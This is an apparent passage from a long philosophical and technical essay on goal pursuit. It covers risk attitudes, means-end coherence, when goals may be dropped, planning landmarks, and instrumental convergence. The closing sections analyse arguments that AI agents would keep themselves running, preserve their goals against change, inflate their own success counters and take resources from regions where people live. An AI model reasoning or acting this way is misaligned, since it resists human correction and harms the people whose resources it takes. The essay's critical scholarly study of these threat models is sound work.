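Later work gave the rule much less support. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies of various species. When the amount of food varied, the animals mostly preferred the constant option and were sometimes indifferent, though in some studies their preference depended on the energy budget. When the delay before the food varied, they always preferred the variable option. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) reports that only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch between constant and variable amounts. It also reports that monkeys and people tend to stay with a variable option after a good result and leave it after a bad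 one. The rule never predicts leaving after a bad result, because a bad result makes the animal need luck more.

More recent experiments only partly fit the rule. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats spent less time in risky patches than in standard ones when the patches were close together. When longer travel made food harder to get, they spent equal time in both. This shift was in the predicted direction, but the rats never preferred the risky patches.

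The evidence gives reason to doubt that animals follow the rule, or that experimenters know what an animal's goal is. It does not affect the arithmetic, which holds for any agent that needs 50 units and nothing else. Houston and Rosenström note that an animal with several nights to survive gains from food beyond tonight's threshold, because it avoids starting tomorrow with very low reserves. An animal may also have a second threshold, such as the energy it needs to breed. Suppose survival without breeding is worth 5, survival with breeding 7, and death 0. A steady patch that guarantees survival without breeding is worth 5. A moderately variable patch that guarantees survival and gives an even chance of breeding is worth 6. A highly variable patch that gives an even chance of breeding or death is worth 3.5. Such an animal should prefer moderate risk, as rufous hummingbirds did in one experiment.

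### Whether the utility function already covers risk

In all these examples, the attitude to risk follows from the goal. The gambler and the hungry bird take risks only because they have no safe route to the target. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can also have an attitude to risk that is separate from how much it values each outcome.

On the orthodox view, a rational agent maximises expected utility, so any caution about risk has to come from its utility function. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak compares two people who would both rather have $50 than an even chance of $0 or $100. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would get as much from the second $50 as from the first but does not want to risk getting nothing. Orthodox theory represents both with a utility function that rises more slowly as the amount grows. Buchak argues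 that this describes Alice correctly but not Bob.

Buchak's alternative adds a third element to utilities and probabilities, a risk function r. For a gamble that yields a better outcome with probability p and a worse one otherwise, the risk-weighted expected utility is

u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse)).

The agent starts from the worst it could get and adds the possible gain, weighted by r(p) instead of its probability p. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and the agent values every dollar equally, an even chance of $0 or $100 is worth 0.25 × 100 = $25. Buchak argues that beliefs and desires do not settle how to pursue one's ends. A person must also decide how much weight to give a guarantee of something good compared with a chance of something better, and different people can reasonably decide differently. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*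 that Buchak accepts maximising expected utility as one rational way to choose.

The main evidence is how people respond to two choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. In the first, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In the second, most prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility function makes both preferences maximise expected utility, but Buchak's theory allows both. Let nothing be worth 0, $1 million worth 1 and $5 million worth 2, with r(p) = p². In the first choice, the 10% chance is then worth 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 and the 11% chance is worth 0.0121. In the second, the gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, and the certain $1 million is worth 1.

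One orthodox reply is that these preferences are common but irrational. Both options in each choice share an 89% chance of the same result, which is nothing in the first choice and $1 million in the second. The independence axiom requires the agent to ignore that shared part, and without it the two choices are identical. Buchak answers that the shared part affects the gamble as a whole. In the second choice it makes a guaranteed million possible, and an agent may care about guarantees.

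Buchak also cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. If a utility function that never gets steeper explains this refusal, the same person must refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so the utility function probably doesn't fully explain caution about small bets. The theorem doesn't show that Buchak's explanation is right, and Rabin suggested that people are cautious partly because they mind losses more than they welcome equal gains.

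Another orthodox reply is to describe the outcomes more finely. Because of regret, getting nothing may be worse after turning down a certain million than when it was always the likely result. If the utility function includes that difference, Allais's choices can maximise expected utility. *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2016) argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. Even if it can, this is a doubtful advantage, because expected utility theory rules nothing out if an analyst may split outcomes without limit, just as a goal about the whole course of events can fit any behaviour. The finer description is convincing when the agent would feel regret, but Bob might feel none and still want the guarantee.

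Under Buchak's theory, an agent's choices can depend on whether it evaluates its decisions separately or as one plan, a difficulty that resembles the problem of sharing a risk limit among steps. An agent that values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p² would refuse to pay $30 for one even chance of $0 or $100, because that chance is worth $25 to it. Two independent chances together are worth 0.75² × 100 + 0.25² × 100 = $62.50, so the same agent would pay $60 for the pair. An orthodox agent that values every dollar equally would pay up to $50 for each chance in either case.

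Buchak requires r to increase with p, so that a better chance of a good outcome always makes a gamble more attractive. This excludes the maximin rule, which ranks gambles only by their worst possible outcome and therefore ranks an even chance of $0 or $100 equally with an even chance of $0 or $1. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) extends the theory by allowing infinite weights. An agent can then give the worst outcome priority over everything else and still prefer the chance of $100 to the chance of $1.

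For a threshold goal, the two theories rank options in the same order. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the risk-weighted value of a strategy is r(P), where P is its chance of success. Since r always increases with P, the strategy with the highest chance of success also has the highest value. Even an agent who is very cautious in Buchak's sense should play boldly if it only cares about reaching $200.

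The theories can still differ on whether to try at all. Suppose the traveller could cancel the trip and do something else that is certain to go well. On the same scale, an orthodox traveller who sets out only with at least a 90% chance of arriving in time must value the alternative at 0.9. A traveller with r(p) = p² would require the same 90% chance if the alternative were worth 0.81. We cannot tell from this requirement alone whether the traveller likes the alternative more or tolerates risk less.

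## What holding a goal requires, and when it may be given up

Suppose the trains have stopped, so the traveller's only admissible strategy is to ask which road is open and then drive. A traveller who knows this and still intends to arrive by 18:00, but does not intend to ask, is making a mistake that philosophers call means-end incoherence. Philosophers disagree about how the traveller must correct it and about whether a rational agent may simply drop its goal.

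### Means-end coherence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an exact statement of the fault. A person is incoherent if, at one and the same time, they

- intend an end E;
- believe that they will achieve E only if they now intend the means M;
- do not intend M.

The wording of the belief matters. A dentist who intends to remove a tooth may know that this will cause pain, but need not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not they do. It won't come out unless the dentist intends to use the instruments. The word "now" matters too, because a new doctoral student doesn't yet have to intend to hand in the final paperwork if they can trust themselves to form that intention when the time comes.

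People can also believe something without being certain of it. Suppose someone believes that they will arrive on time only if they steal a neighbour's car, which they refuse to do, but sees a very small chance of making it by bicycle. Some philosophers think this person can still rationally intend to arrive on time. The encyclopedia suggests that arriving on time can be their aim but not their intention. A risk limit makes such cases easier to describe, because a very small chance is clearly not enough for a traveller who requires a 90% chance of arriving on time.

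The philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005) that it is often rational to have a goal without intending any means to it. Two hours before visiting a friend across town, Raz has not decided whether to go by underground, bus, taxi or on foot. Someone may intend to retire to the seaside in 20 years, make no plans for ten years, and then drop the idea without ever having been irrational. Even a smoker who is sure that the only way to quit is to stop completely may need time to build up resolve. Under the exact statement, none of these people is incoherent unless they believe they have to form the intention now.

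### Two readings of the requirement

Let E stand for intending the end, B for believing that the means is necessary, M for intending the means, and R for "rationality requires". The requirement then has two readings:

- **Narrow scope:** if E and B, then R(M).
- **Wide scope:** R(if E and B, then M).

On the narrow reading, rationality requires the traveller to intend to ask. On the wide reading, which Brunero uses in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, rationality only prohibits intending to make the trip and believing that asking is necessary while not intending to ask. The traveller can comply by intending to ask, by giving up the trip, or by ceasing to believe that asking is necessary.

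The main argument for the wide reading uses the example of a politician who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires intending to kill a rival. If we ought to do whatever rationality requires, the narrow reading implies that the politician ought to intend the murder. The wide reading implies only that the politician ought to intend the murder, drop the belief, or stop intending to stay in power.

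Critics object that the wide reading treats the three ways out as equally good, when giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two and giving up the end seems more like escaping the requirement than complying with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* lists Schroeder and Kolodny among those who press this symmetry objection, and Way, Brunero and Shpall among those who reply to such objections. A defender can say that the requirement only forbids a combination and that other standards determine which way out is best. Beliefs should follow the evidence, for example, so a traveller who has learned nothing new has no good reason to stop believing that asking is necessary. This answers the first complaint well. The second seems weaker anyway, since it is sensible to cancel a trip because the only way to make it isn't worth the trouble.

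A harder case is a politician who can change neither the intention to stay in power nor the belief that this requires murdering the rival. The politician can then satisfy the wide requirement only by intending the murder. If people ought to take every necessary means to what they ought to do, the politician ought to intend it after all. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, replies that we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves, and that someone who cannot revise an end is not governing themselves in that matter. Brunero objects that a person who doesn't know their end is fixed may still deliberate carefully about the means, which looks like self-government.

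Another reply is to deny that someone who ought to achieve an end always ought to take the necessary means. Professor Procrastinate, for example, ought to review a book and can do so only by accepting the commission, but he would probably accept and never write the review, so it is doubtful that he ought to accept. Kiesewetter resists this conclusion because Procrastinate would then be unable to do everything he ought to do, namely write the review and decline the commission.

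On either reading, if a coherent agent intends an end and believes a means is necessary for it, an analyst can conclude only that the agent will take the means or give up the end or the belief. To predict that the agent will take the means, the analyst needs evidence that it will keep both.

### Reasons for any one sufficient plan

Philosophers also dispute whether adopting a goal gives an agent a reason to take the means to it. According to Brunero's *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, Schroeder and Korsgaard think it does, while Scanlon and Chang think an intention matters only as a tie-breaker between options the agent has sufficient reason to choose. Bratman and Broome reject both because these views would let people create reasons just by deciding to do something, which philosophers call bootstrapping. In *The Bootstrapping Objection*, Piller (2013) argues that all versions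 of this objection fail.

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, sides with those who think intentions are not reasons. A would-be murderer does not acquire a reason to poison someone by making the death a goal. Reasons for the means come from whatever makes the end worth pursuing, whether or not the agent pursues it. Raz's example is Annabel, who cares only about her career but still has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old.

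Under Raz's "facilitative principle", an agent with an undefeated reason to do something has a reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the plans that would help it do so. Someone with good reason to be in Oxford has reason to drive, take the train or the bus, or ask a friend for a lift. The reason for going doesn't favour any of these plans over the others, so the person is often free to choose. The plans may still differ in other ways. When the trains are running, a traveller with €100 has a reason to take the train and a reason to ask and drive, but the train costs €25 more.

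An agent has this reason to take a step in a plan only if the plan is feasible. If Raz has reason to visit a grandmother on Easter Island today but no planes are flying, the reason to visit remains, but there is no reason to buy a ticket. The agent must also have adopted the plan. For example, filling the car with petrol does not help someone who is going by train.

A choice that starts out free can become less free as the agent acts on it. Suppose films A and B are equally worth seeing, and you have time for only one. Raz holds that you have a reason to buy a ticket for A and a reason to buy one for B, but no reason to buy both. Once you have a ticket for A, the case for seeing A is stronger.

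Broome objects that the principle supports absurd means. Someone who has reason not to feel hungry this afternoon could avoid hunger by eating lunch or by killing themselves, and surely has no reason at all to do the second. Raz answers that there may be such a reason, but one so heavily outweighed that mentioning it would be misleading. Ryan Millsap gives an example of a more practical problem. Kenny needs a loaf and a cake for a display. Baking a giant loaf is one way to bake a loaf, but it would leave no flour for the cake. An analyst can avoid this error by checking each step against the whole goal.

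*Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* (2020) raises a different objection to theories that ignore what the agent has decided. When someone could reasonably pursue either of two incompatible ends, a step that is necessary but not sufficient for one of them is pointless unless they intend to pursue that end. Raz's condition on single steps partly answers this objection, but does so by making the reason for a step depend on which plan the agent has adopted.

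### Plans as filters

Choosing between plans takes time, and an agent that kept reconsidering its choice would get little done. The plans it has already adopted reduce this work by ruling out options that conflict with them. Bratman points out in *Rational Planning Agency* that plans also raise new questions about means. For example, someone who plans to read a certain book today has to decide whether to borrow or buy it.

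*What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2009) extends the idea of a filter from plans to goals. A philosopher who has to submit a paper on Thursday will typically stop considering a week of climbing in remote mountains. Edvardsson Björnberg calls this a "filter of admissibility", but it excludes options that are incompatible with existing commitments, which may include some that are admissible in the sense of meeting the budget, the risk limit and the other constraints. A traveller with €100 who has settled on the €80 train will not consider a €30 present for a friend, but could afford it after settling on asking and driving instead.

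The obvious objection to filtering is that a bad plan shouldn't determine which options an agent considers. Bratman holds that an agent needs a special reason to give up a plan it has adopted, according to *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Someone who chose foolishly might then never consider the better options that the plan excludes.

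Bratman and colleagues allow for this with a "filter override", a list of conditions under which the agent considers an option even though it conflicts with a plan. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* gives the example of someone who has booked a train and a hotel for a Broadway musical in New York. A favourite artist then announces a show in the Washington area. The override makes the agent compare the two options, but it may still decide to go to New York.

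Like the filter, the override has to be quick, so it will also make mistakes. If it were always right about when deliberation would change the plan, the agent would have no need to deliberate. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever an incompatible option is valuable enough in at least one respect, provided the agent can assess that respect with almost no effort. A show by a favourite artist may well meet this condition. The rule could miss an option that is slightly better in many respects but outstanding in none.

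The filter can therefore keep a bad plan in place without making it a good one. The agent accepts this so that it doesn't have to reconsider everything. This defence applies only when deliberation takes substantial time or computing power. As Cariani notes, an agent with ample computing power for its task doesn't need a separate filter.

### Long projects

Some goals take so long to reach that they may require nothing today. Tenenbaum builds a theory of instrumental rationality around actions that extend over time and often have gaps. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, not everything a baker does while baking a cake is a means to the cake. The baker might check on the cat between turning on the oven and whipping the eggs. Paul (2023) explains in *Rational powers and inaction* that getting in shape likewise demands little at any particular moment, as long as the person exercises enough over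 time.

Suppose "enough" means 100 sessions in a 365-day year, with at most one a day. On 1 January, the person can skip 265 days and still succeed, so exercising that day is not a necessary means. If they skip the first 265 days, they have to exercise on each of the remaining 100. In general, today's session is necessary only if the number of days left, including today, equals the number of sessions still needed.

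Most people who want to get in shape have no such number in mind, and 99 sessions would presumably do as well as 100. There may then be no single day of rest that makes the difference between success and failure, so someone could rest every day for the same good reason and never get in shape. Tenenbaum therefore applies the standard to the whole pattern of exercise and rest, so that a person who rests too often fails to pursue the goal rationally even if no single day of rest was a mistake.

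Paul asks how people can avoid resting too often. The best method may be a strict rule, such as never skipping a planned session, even though skipping a single session would do no harm. If so, people can have good practical reasons to treat a plan as binding even when no principle of rationality requires it.

Brunero objects that Tenenbaum's theory misses some clear cases of irrationality because its requirements apply to actions rather than intentions. Suppose someone decides to swim in a race tomorrow and knows they must register now, because registration is about to close, but does not intend to register. They are incoherent even though they have not yet done anything towards the race. Tenenbaum could say that the decision itself began the action, which has a gap at the start. Brunero replies that some further action must follow the gap, and if the person never does anything towards the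 race, there is no extended action for the gap to belong to. This reply seems right, and Brunero considers repairing the theory by letting intentions set requirements too.

Uncertainty causes another difficulty, because the theory initially assumes that agents know their ends are achievable and know sufficient means to them (Tenenbaum 2023). Tenenbaum says that people who lack such means can only try to achieve the end, which is a different action. Paul objects that staying out all night is not obviously incompatible with trying to complete a marathon the next day, yet a rational runner would rule it out because it is incompatible with completing the marathon. The standard for ruling out actions therefore seems to come from the end itself. A risk limit captures this without a separate goal of trying, because it excludes the late night if that would make the chance of finishing too low.

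### Whether an agent may drop its goal

If people can give up a goal to avoid incoherence, it may seem that rationality never requires them to keep one. Yet Bostrom and others expect many kinds of agents to protect their goals as a means to achieving them, and Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds a bias towards preserving desires even when they are chosen at random. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons its goal does not, by doing so, fail to take a required means to any goal it has. Their claim concerns only means-rationality, which is about taking suitable means to an end, and not ends-rationality, which is about choosing ends for good reasons.

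A critic tests the argument of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, quoted in the online discussion of the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. She paints all day but doesn't press it, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished.

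According to Southan and colleagues, Marian is never means-irrational. On day 1 she has the goal and does that day's painting. On day 2 she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will lack a means you need later, as Marian would if she threw away the next day's paint. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because she fails to paint only after she no longer has the goal.

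The critic replies that an agent is means-irrational when she doesn't take a necessary means to her goal, and that this can happen before anything has failed. When Marian decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall to be blue and can see that it won't be unless she presses.

Whether Marian is means-end incoherent depends on when she gives up the goal. If she keeps it throughout day 1, believes that she has to press the button and does not intend to, she is incoherent, and the critic is right. But if she gives up the goal at the moment she decides not to press, she is never incoherent. Neither the wide nor the narrow reading then requires her to press, so Southan and colleagues are right about this version of the story.

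We still don't know which choice Marian would make. Suppose that without the button she would want only to rest on day 2. In the table, 1 means the goal is met and 0 means it is not.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Judged by her day 1 goal | Judged by her day 2 goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the button | Finishes the wall | 1 | 1 |
| Does not press it | Rests | 0 | 1 |

An agent that judges the future by its present goal will press the button, but one that judges each future by the goal it would have in that future is indifferent, and would not press if pressing had any downside. A reader points out in the same discussion that the second agent would like to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve.

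Southan replies that the argument assumes neither kind of agent and is not a prediction of what any agent will do. An agent might judge the future by its present goal but disregard any failure that happens once it no longer has the goal. In effect, Marian's goal would be that the wall is blue if she still wants it to be. Some human goals are like this. Someone who wants lunch only because they are hungry would not mind losing their appetite. Other goals are unconditional, and another reader gives the example of Gandhi, who presumably would not have agreed to become someone who no longer minded murder.

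The dispute therefore depends partly on how we describe the outcomes the agent cares about. Means-end coherence allows an agent to abandon a goal. But an agent that bases every choice on an unconditional goal, including choices about its own future goals, will not choose to abandon that goal if it expects to achieve less of it as a result.

Sometimes Marian could get the wall painted without pressing the button to keep her goal. If her new goal on day 2 were to use up the blue paint on that wall, she would finish painting it anyway. She could also hire a painter on day 1. And if the only risk were a 5% chance of losing the goal overnight, and she accepted a 10% risk of failure, pressing the button would be optional.

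### When nothing is admissible

With €50 and a 10% risk limit, the traveller has no admissible option. Each of these changes would resolve the problem.

| Change | What the traveller can then do |
|---|---|
| Find another €5 | Ask, then drive (0.95) |
| Get a free road report at noon | Drive the open road for €50 (0.96) |
| Accept a 20% risk | Take the bus (0.80) |
| Move the deadline to 20:00 | Take the bus, if at least 90% of buses arrive by then |
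| Give up the trip | Anything else with the day |

Finding more money or information doesn't change the goal or the risk limit, so it makes sense to try this first if they are easy to get. The traveller should count what it takes to get them, including the time spent looking.

The traveller can reasonably accept more risk if they set the limit without knowing that no option would meet it, and would rather have an 80% chance of arriving than spend the day on something else. It would be unreasonable to keep the limit and raise the estimate for the bus from 80% to 90% because no other option is left, since the traveller has no new evidence about the bus.

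A weaker goal should still serve the purpose of the original one. If the traveller wants to see a sick friend and the hospital admits visitors until 21:00, arriving by 20:00 may be good enough. Edvardsson Björnberg gives an example of a substitute that does not serve the original purpose. A police department that wants to solve more violent crimes sets itself the goal of solving a higher percentage of sex crimes, then removes from its list any that it has not solved within three weeks. The percentage can rise without the police solving any more crimes.

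Sometimes an agent can achieve each of its goals but not all of them together. Brunero quotes Tenenbaum's rule that a rational agent then abandons at least one goal from the smallest group that it cannot achieve together. Suppose the traveller with €100, who cannot afford both the €80 train and the €30 present, also wants a €15 lunch. Skipping lunch would still leave too little money for both the train and the present, so the traveller has to give up one of them, but the rule does not determine which.

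If the traveller gives up the trip, what to do next depends on why they wanted to go. Bratman and colleagues note that when an abandoned plan was a means to something the agent still intends, the agent has to look for another, such as telephoning the friend. If the plan served no larger intention, the desire behind it may still lead to a new plan when an opportunity arises.

Continuing to intend something one believes impossible also has a drawback. Way points out that intending an end without intending the means wastes mental effort, such as monitoring one's progress. A traveller who drops the intention to arrive by 18:00 can still take the bus and hope to be on time, but no longer has to turn down other plans that would make arriving on time less likely.

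## Finding steps that many different goals require

To find steps that many goals require, an analyst can identify the steps that every successful plan for each goal includes, then compare the results across goals. For example, if all of a traveller's likely destinations lie beyond the same bridge, an observer who doesn't know the destination can predict that the traveller will cross that bridge.

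### Landmarks

Planning researchers call a fact a landmark if it is true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia point out in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) that the starting facts and the goal itself are always landmarks, so only the ones in between are informative. If no plan reaches the goal, every fact is a landmark, because no plan leaves it out. The analyst should therefore first check that the goal is achievable.

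A landmark can also be a set of facts, at least one of which must become true. With €100 and a 10% risk limit, the traveller from the earlier sections must take the train or ask which road is open, though neither step is necessary by itself.

Porteous, Sebastia and Hoffmann, in *On the Extraction, Ordering, and Usage of Landmarks in Planning*, give the example of a small road map on which someone who wants to get from city A to city D can go either through B and then C, or through E. Keyder, Richter and Helmert, in *Sound and Complete Landmarks for And/Or Graphs*, describe a rule for finding landmarks. An action requires everything that any of its preconditions requires. A fact requires itself, plus whatever is required by every one of the actions that can bring it about.

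| City | Ways in | Cities on every route there |
|---|---|---|
| A | Start | A |
| B | From A | A, B |
| E | From A | A, E |
| C | From B | A, B, C |
| D | From C or from E | A, D |

The routes to D through C include A, B and C, and the route through E includes A and E. They share only A, so no city in between is a landmark. If a landslide closed the road from C to D, E would become a landmark.

The method of Porteous and colleagues works backward from the goal, listing the preconditions shared by the quickest ways to achieve it. Here the quickest way to D is through E, so the method wrongly proposes E as a landmark. A second step removes every action that leads to E and tests whether the goal can still be reached. D can still be reached through B and C, so the method rejects E as a landmark.

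Running this removal test exactly would be slow, because deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, as Hoffmann and colleagues prove. Their program therefore tests an easier problem in which actions never make anything false, so someone who pays for a ticket still has the money. Any step that is necessary in the easier problem is also necessary in the real one, but the test can miss steps that are necessary only in the real one. Suppose a traveller wants a ticket and a present but has only enough cash for one of them. Every successful plan then includes a visit to a cash machine. In the easier problem, the traveller can buy both with the same cash, so the test does not identify the visit as necessary.

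Keyder and colleagues find more of these landmarks by treating combinations of facts as single facts. Tracking pairs, for example, shows that the traveller cannot have both the ticket and enough cash for the present without visiting the machine. With large enough combinations, the method finds every landmark that is part of the goal or a precondition of some action in every plan. However, the calculation grows exponentially with the size of the combinations.

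Another approach is to predict landmarks from similar problems. *From domain-landmark graph learning to problem-landmark graph generation* (2025) reports that this approach found more landmarks than two standard methods in almost every type of problem. Some predictions were false, but more than 90% were correct in 9 of the 11 types.

The order of landmarks can matter too. Some orders are necessary, as when a robot arm has to hold a block before it can stack it. Others usually just save effort. In an example from Hoffmann and colleagues, block D sits on block C, and the goal is to have C on A and B on D. Putting B on D first wastes effort, because B has to come off again before D can be moved off C. But these effort-saving orders can't always be followed. In the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs one at a time, requiring such orders would rule out every solution.

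### Comparing several goals

Landmarks are usually specific to one problem. Hanou, Dumančić and de Weerdt (2025), in *Revisiting Landmarks*, describe a truck that delivers packages on a grid. If the destination moves to another square, half of the landmarks no longer hold. But whatever the package and destination, the truck has to carry the package before delivering it. Hanou and colleagues' program learns general landmarks like this one from a few small solved problems, and they help it solve some larger ones.

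Suppose someone lives on one side of a river with a single bridge, and might have any of four errands.

| Errand | Where | Steps in every successful plan |
|---|---|---|
| Post a parcel | Far side | Wrap the parcel, cross the bridge |
| See a doctor | Far side | Make an appointment, cross the bridge |
| Return a library book | Far side | Find the book, cross the bridge |
| Buy bread | Near side | Take some money |

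The three errands on the far side share one step, crossing the bridge. The fourth errand does not require it, so all four together have no step in common. Adding a goal can never lengthen the list of shared steps, and a single goal that requires none of them can empty it. An impossible errand, such as shopping at a store that has closed for good, would not shorten the list. A landmark is a step that every successful plan includes, and an impossible errand has no successful plans, so every step counts as a landmark for it. The analyst should leave such goals out because they make the steps seem to be shared by more goals than they are.

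The shared steps also depend on the situation and on how the analyst describes them. If a ferry starts running, errands on the far side of the river no longer require the bridge, but they still require crossing the river. General descriptions stay true through more changes than specific ones, but they are less useful for predicting exactly what someone will do.

A single exception can leave no step that every goal requires, so a claim about "almost any goal" has to be about a large share of goals. Some theorems estimate that share by counting goals. The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad have criticised arguments that the share is large.

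### The lists of Omohundro and Bostrom

Omohundro and Bostrom each listed steps that they expect advanced AI systems to take for a wide range of goals. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) explains the reasoning using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The table combines the two lists.

| Step | Whose list | Why it helps | When it may not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in working order | Both | A robot that someone has switched off plays no more chess | A copy can carry on, or the goal doesn't extend into the future |
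| Keep the same goal | Both | A later self with another goal would stop pursuing this one | Other agents reward a change of goal |
| Improve its own reasoning | Both | A better method helps with every later decision | Reliable advice costs less |
| State its goal clearly and choose consistently | Omohundro | Later versions need to know what to preserve, and inconsistent choices waste resources | Removing an inconsistency costs more than the inconsistency does |
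| Protect its measure of success | Omohundro | A false count of wins does not win any games | The goal is the count itself |
| Improve technology | Bostrom | The same materials and energy produce more | Learning and installing it costs more than it gains |
| Acquire resources | Both | Almost any plan uses space, time, matter or energy | They cost more to get than they are worth to the agent |

The exceptions are clearest for keeping the same goal. Omohundro gives three cases where an agent could have a reason to change its goal. The goal might refer to its own stored copy, for example by requiring that copy to have the value zero. Storing a rarely used part of the goal might take up too much space. Or the agent might give itself a real desire to retaliate and reveal this to others to deter attacks. Bostrom similarly notes that other agents may be more willing to make a deal with an agent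 that values keeping its promises as an end in itself.

Whether an agent would protect its measure of success depends on how its designer defines success. Suppose the chess robot has an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to make the counter as high as possible, it can raise the number without playing, but a false number would not help a robot whose goal is to win real games.

Most of these steps make success more likely or more complete, but an agent can often reach its goal without them, so they are not landmarks. For example, the traveller with €100 does not need more money, but a traveller who maximised the chance of arriving would have a reason to find enough for the taxi.

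Bostrom argues that even a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips could lead to unlimited resource acquisition. After making the paperclips, an agent could keep using resources to recount and test them, since each check makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. The argument assumes that the agent maximises the probability of success and has no better use for the resources. An agent content with a 99% chance of success could stop checking once it was that confident.

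### Resources that make more actions possible

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) use a mathematical model to work out when an agent will take resources from a part of the world it does not care about. The model divides the world into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent distributes its resources among the regions, and the resources it allots to a region determine which actions it can take there. Each action can change the region's state and use up or produce resources. Resources include energy, matter, and machines that turn one resource into another.

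A strategy in this model is a sequence of actions and a plan for distributing resources. It is feasible if the agent has the resources each action requires when it takes that action. The agent chooses a feasible strategy that leads to the most valuable final state, where a state's value is the sum of the values of its regions.

An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region is worth the same to it. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces at least one new one. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, since they take energy to build but later return it. Their formal definition requires every step to return what it used, so the panels fit only if the analyst treats building them and waiting for them to return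 their energy as one step.

The model leads to three theorems.

- **Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and some optimal strategy leaves free the resources that a cheap lunch there needs. Then at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from the region.
- **Theorem 2.** Let u be the most value the agent can get from the other regions without resources from this one. Suppose the agent is indifferent to this region, and a cheap lunch here would supply what it needs for a plan worth more than u elsewhere. If the agent can carry out both together, every optimal strategy takes new resources from the region.
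- **Theorem 3.** Suppose the agent does care about the region, but its best and worst states differ in value by at most Δ. If the plan in Theorem 2 is worth more than u + Δ, every optimal strategy still takes new resources from the region.

Theorem 1 is weak, because the agent might do equally well by leaving the region alone. Theorem 2 is stronger, and its proof is short. A strategy that takes nothing from the region gets at most u elsewhere. The region adds the same value whatever happens there, so the strategy that uses its resources is better.

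### The bit universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a world made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a 0 or a 1 produces one unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit. Changing a 0 to a 1 or back uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and may give the 1s in some regions more weight than others.

Suppose region V contains four 0s, and the agent values each 1 there at one point. Region H contains four unburnt bits, and the agent is indifferent to them. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves H alone, it has to burn bits in V for energy, and can at best burn two and change the other two to 1s, for a value of 2. If it burns all four bits in H, it can change all four bits in V to 1s, for a value of 4.

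| Bits burnt in H | Bits burnt in V | Bits changed to 1 in V | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Burning a bit in H is a free lunch because it uses no energy. Since u is 2 and the best plan with energy from H is worth 4, Theorem 2 applies. The theorem guarantees that the agent takes something from H, but not that it takes everything. If V began with three 1s and one 0, burning one bit in H would be enough.

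With a threshold goal, burning bits in H can be a landmark. An agent that needs 2 points doesn't have to burn any bits in H, but one that needs 3 has to burn at least two, and one that needs 4 has to burn them all.

Suppose instead that H contains four 1s and the agent values each at w points. Leaving H alone is worth 2 + 4w and burning all of it is worth 4, so the agent should burn H if w is below 0.5 and leave it alone if w is above 0.5. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, since Δ is 4w and 4 is greater than 2 + 4w only when w is below 0.5.

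Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that their agent does not leave H alone, whatever it values. This is true if H contains at least two 0s, because the agent could burn one of them to change the other. But if H contains only 1s and the agent values them enough, it leaves H alone because H is already as the agent wants it.

They interpret H as the part of the world where people live. They reject the physicist Frank Tipler's view that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave people alone. They argue that an agent with plenty of resources elsewhere could take the ones in H as well, unless taking them used up more than they were worth. This reply holds only if the agent has a use for more resources. If a third region held another four bits that the agent did not care about, the agent could burn those to reach a value of 4 in V and would gain nothing by taking resources from H.

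The reply works better for goals that always benefit from more resources. According to LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, an agent would use all the energy it can get if, for every plan, there is a better one that uses one more joule. Making as many paperclips as possible may meet this condition, but filling V with 1s does not, because energy is useless once all four bits are 1s.

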